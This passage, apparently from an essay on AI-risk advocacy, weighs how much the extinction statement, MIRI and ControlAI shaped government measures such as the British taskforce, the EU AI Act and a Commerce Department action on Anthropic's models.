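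The range of signatories may also have helped the extinction statement, since von der Leyen and Sunak could safely quote a sentence backed by company heads and leading scientists. The signatories probably deserve some credit for making extinction a subject that heads of government could mention. They deserve much less credit for what governments then did, because the British taskforce and the AI Act were already under way.

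Alarm clearly helped put AI on the agenda, but there is little sign that claims of near-certain doom did. Officials mostly quoted the sentence that gives no probability, or estimates such as Hinton's. Altman's old remark and Scholz's endorsement are exceptions, though even they say "most likely", not "almost certainly". MIRI could argue, perhaps correctly, that its influence is mostly private. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified at the Canadian hearings that followed ControlAI's briefings, but outsiders cannot check how much he changed anyone's mind.

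The breadth of the coalitions and the alarm in their statements do little to explain the binding measures. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models without a coalition asking it to, and it did not need a scientific consensus or the public's consent to allow them back three weeks later.
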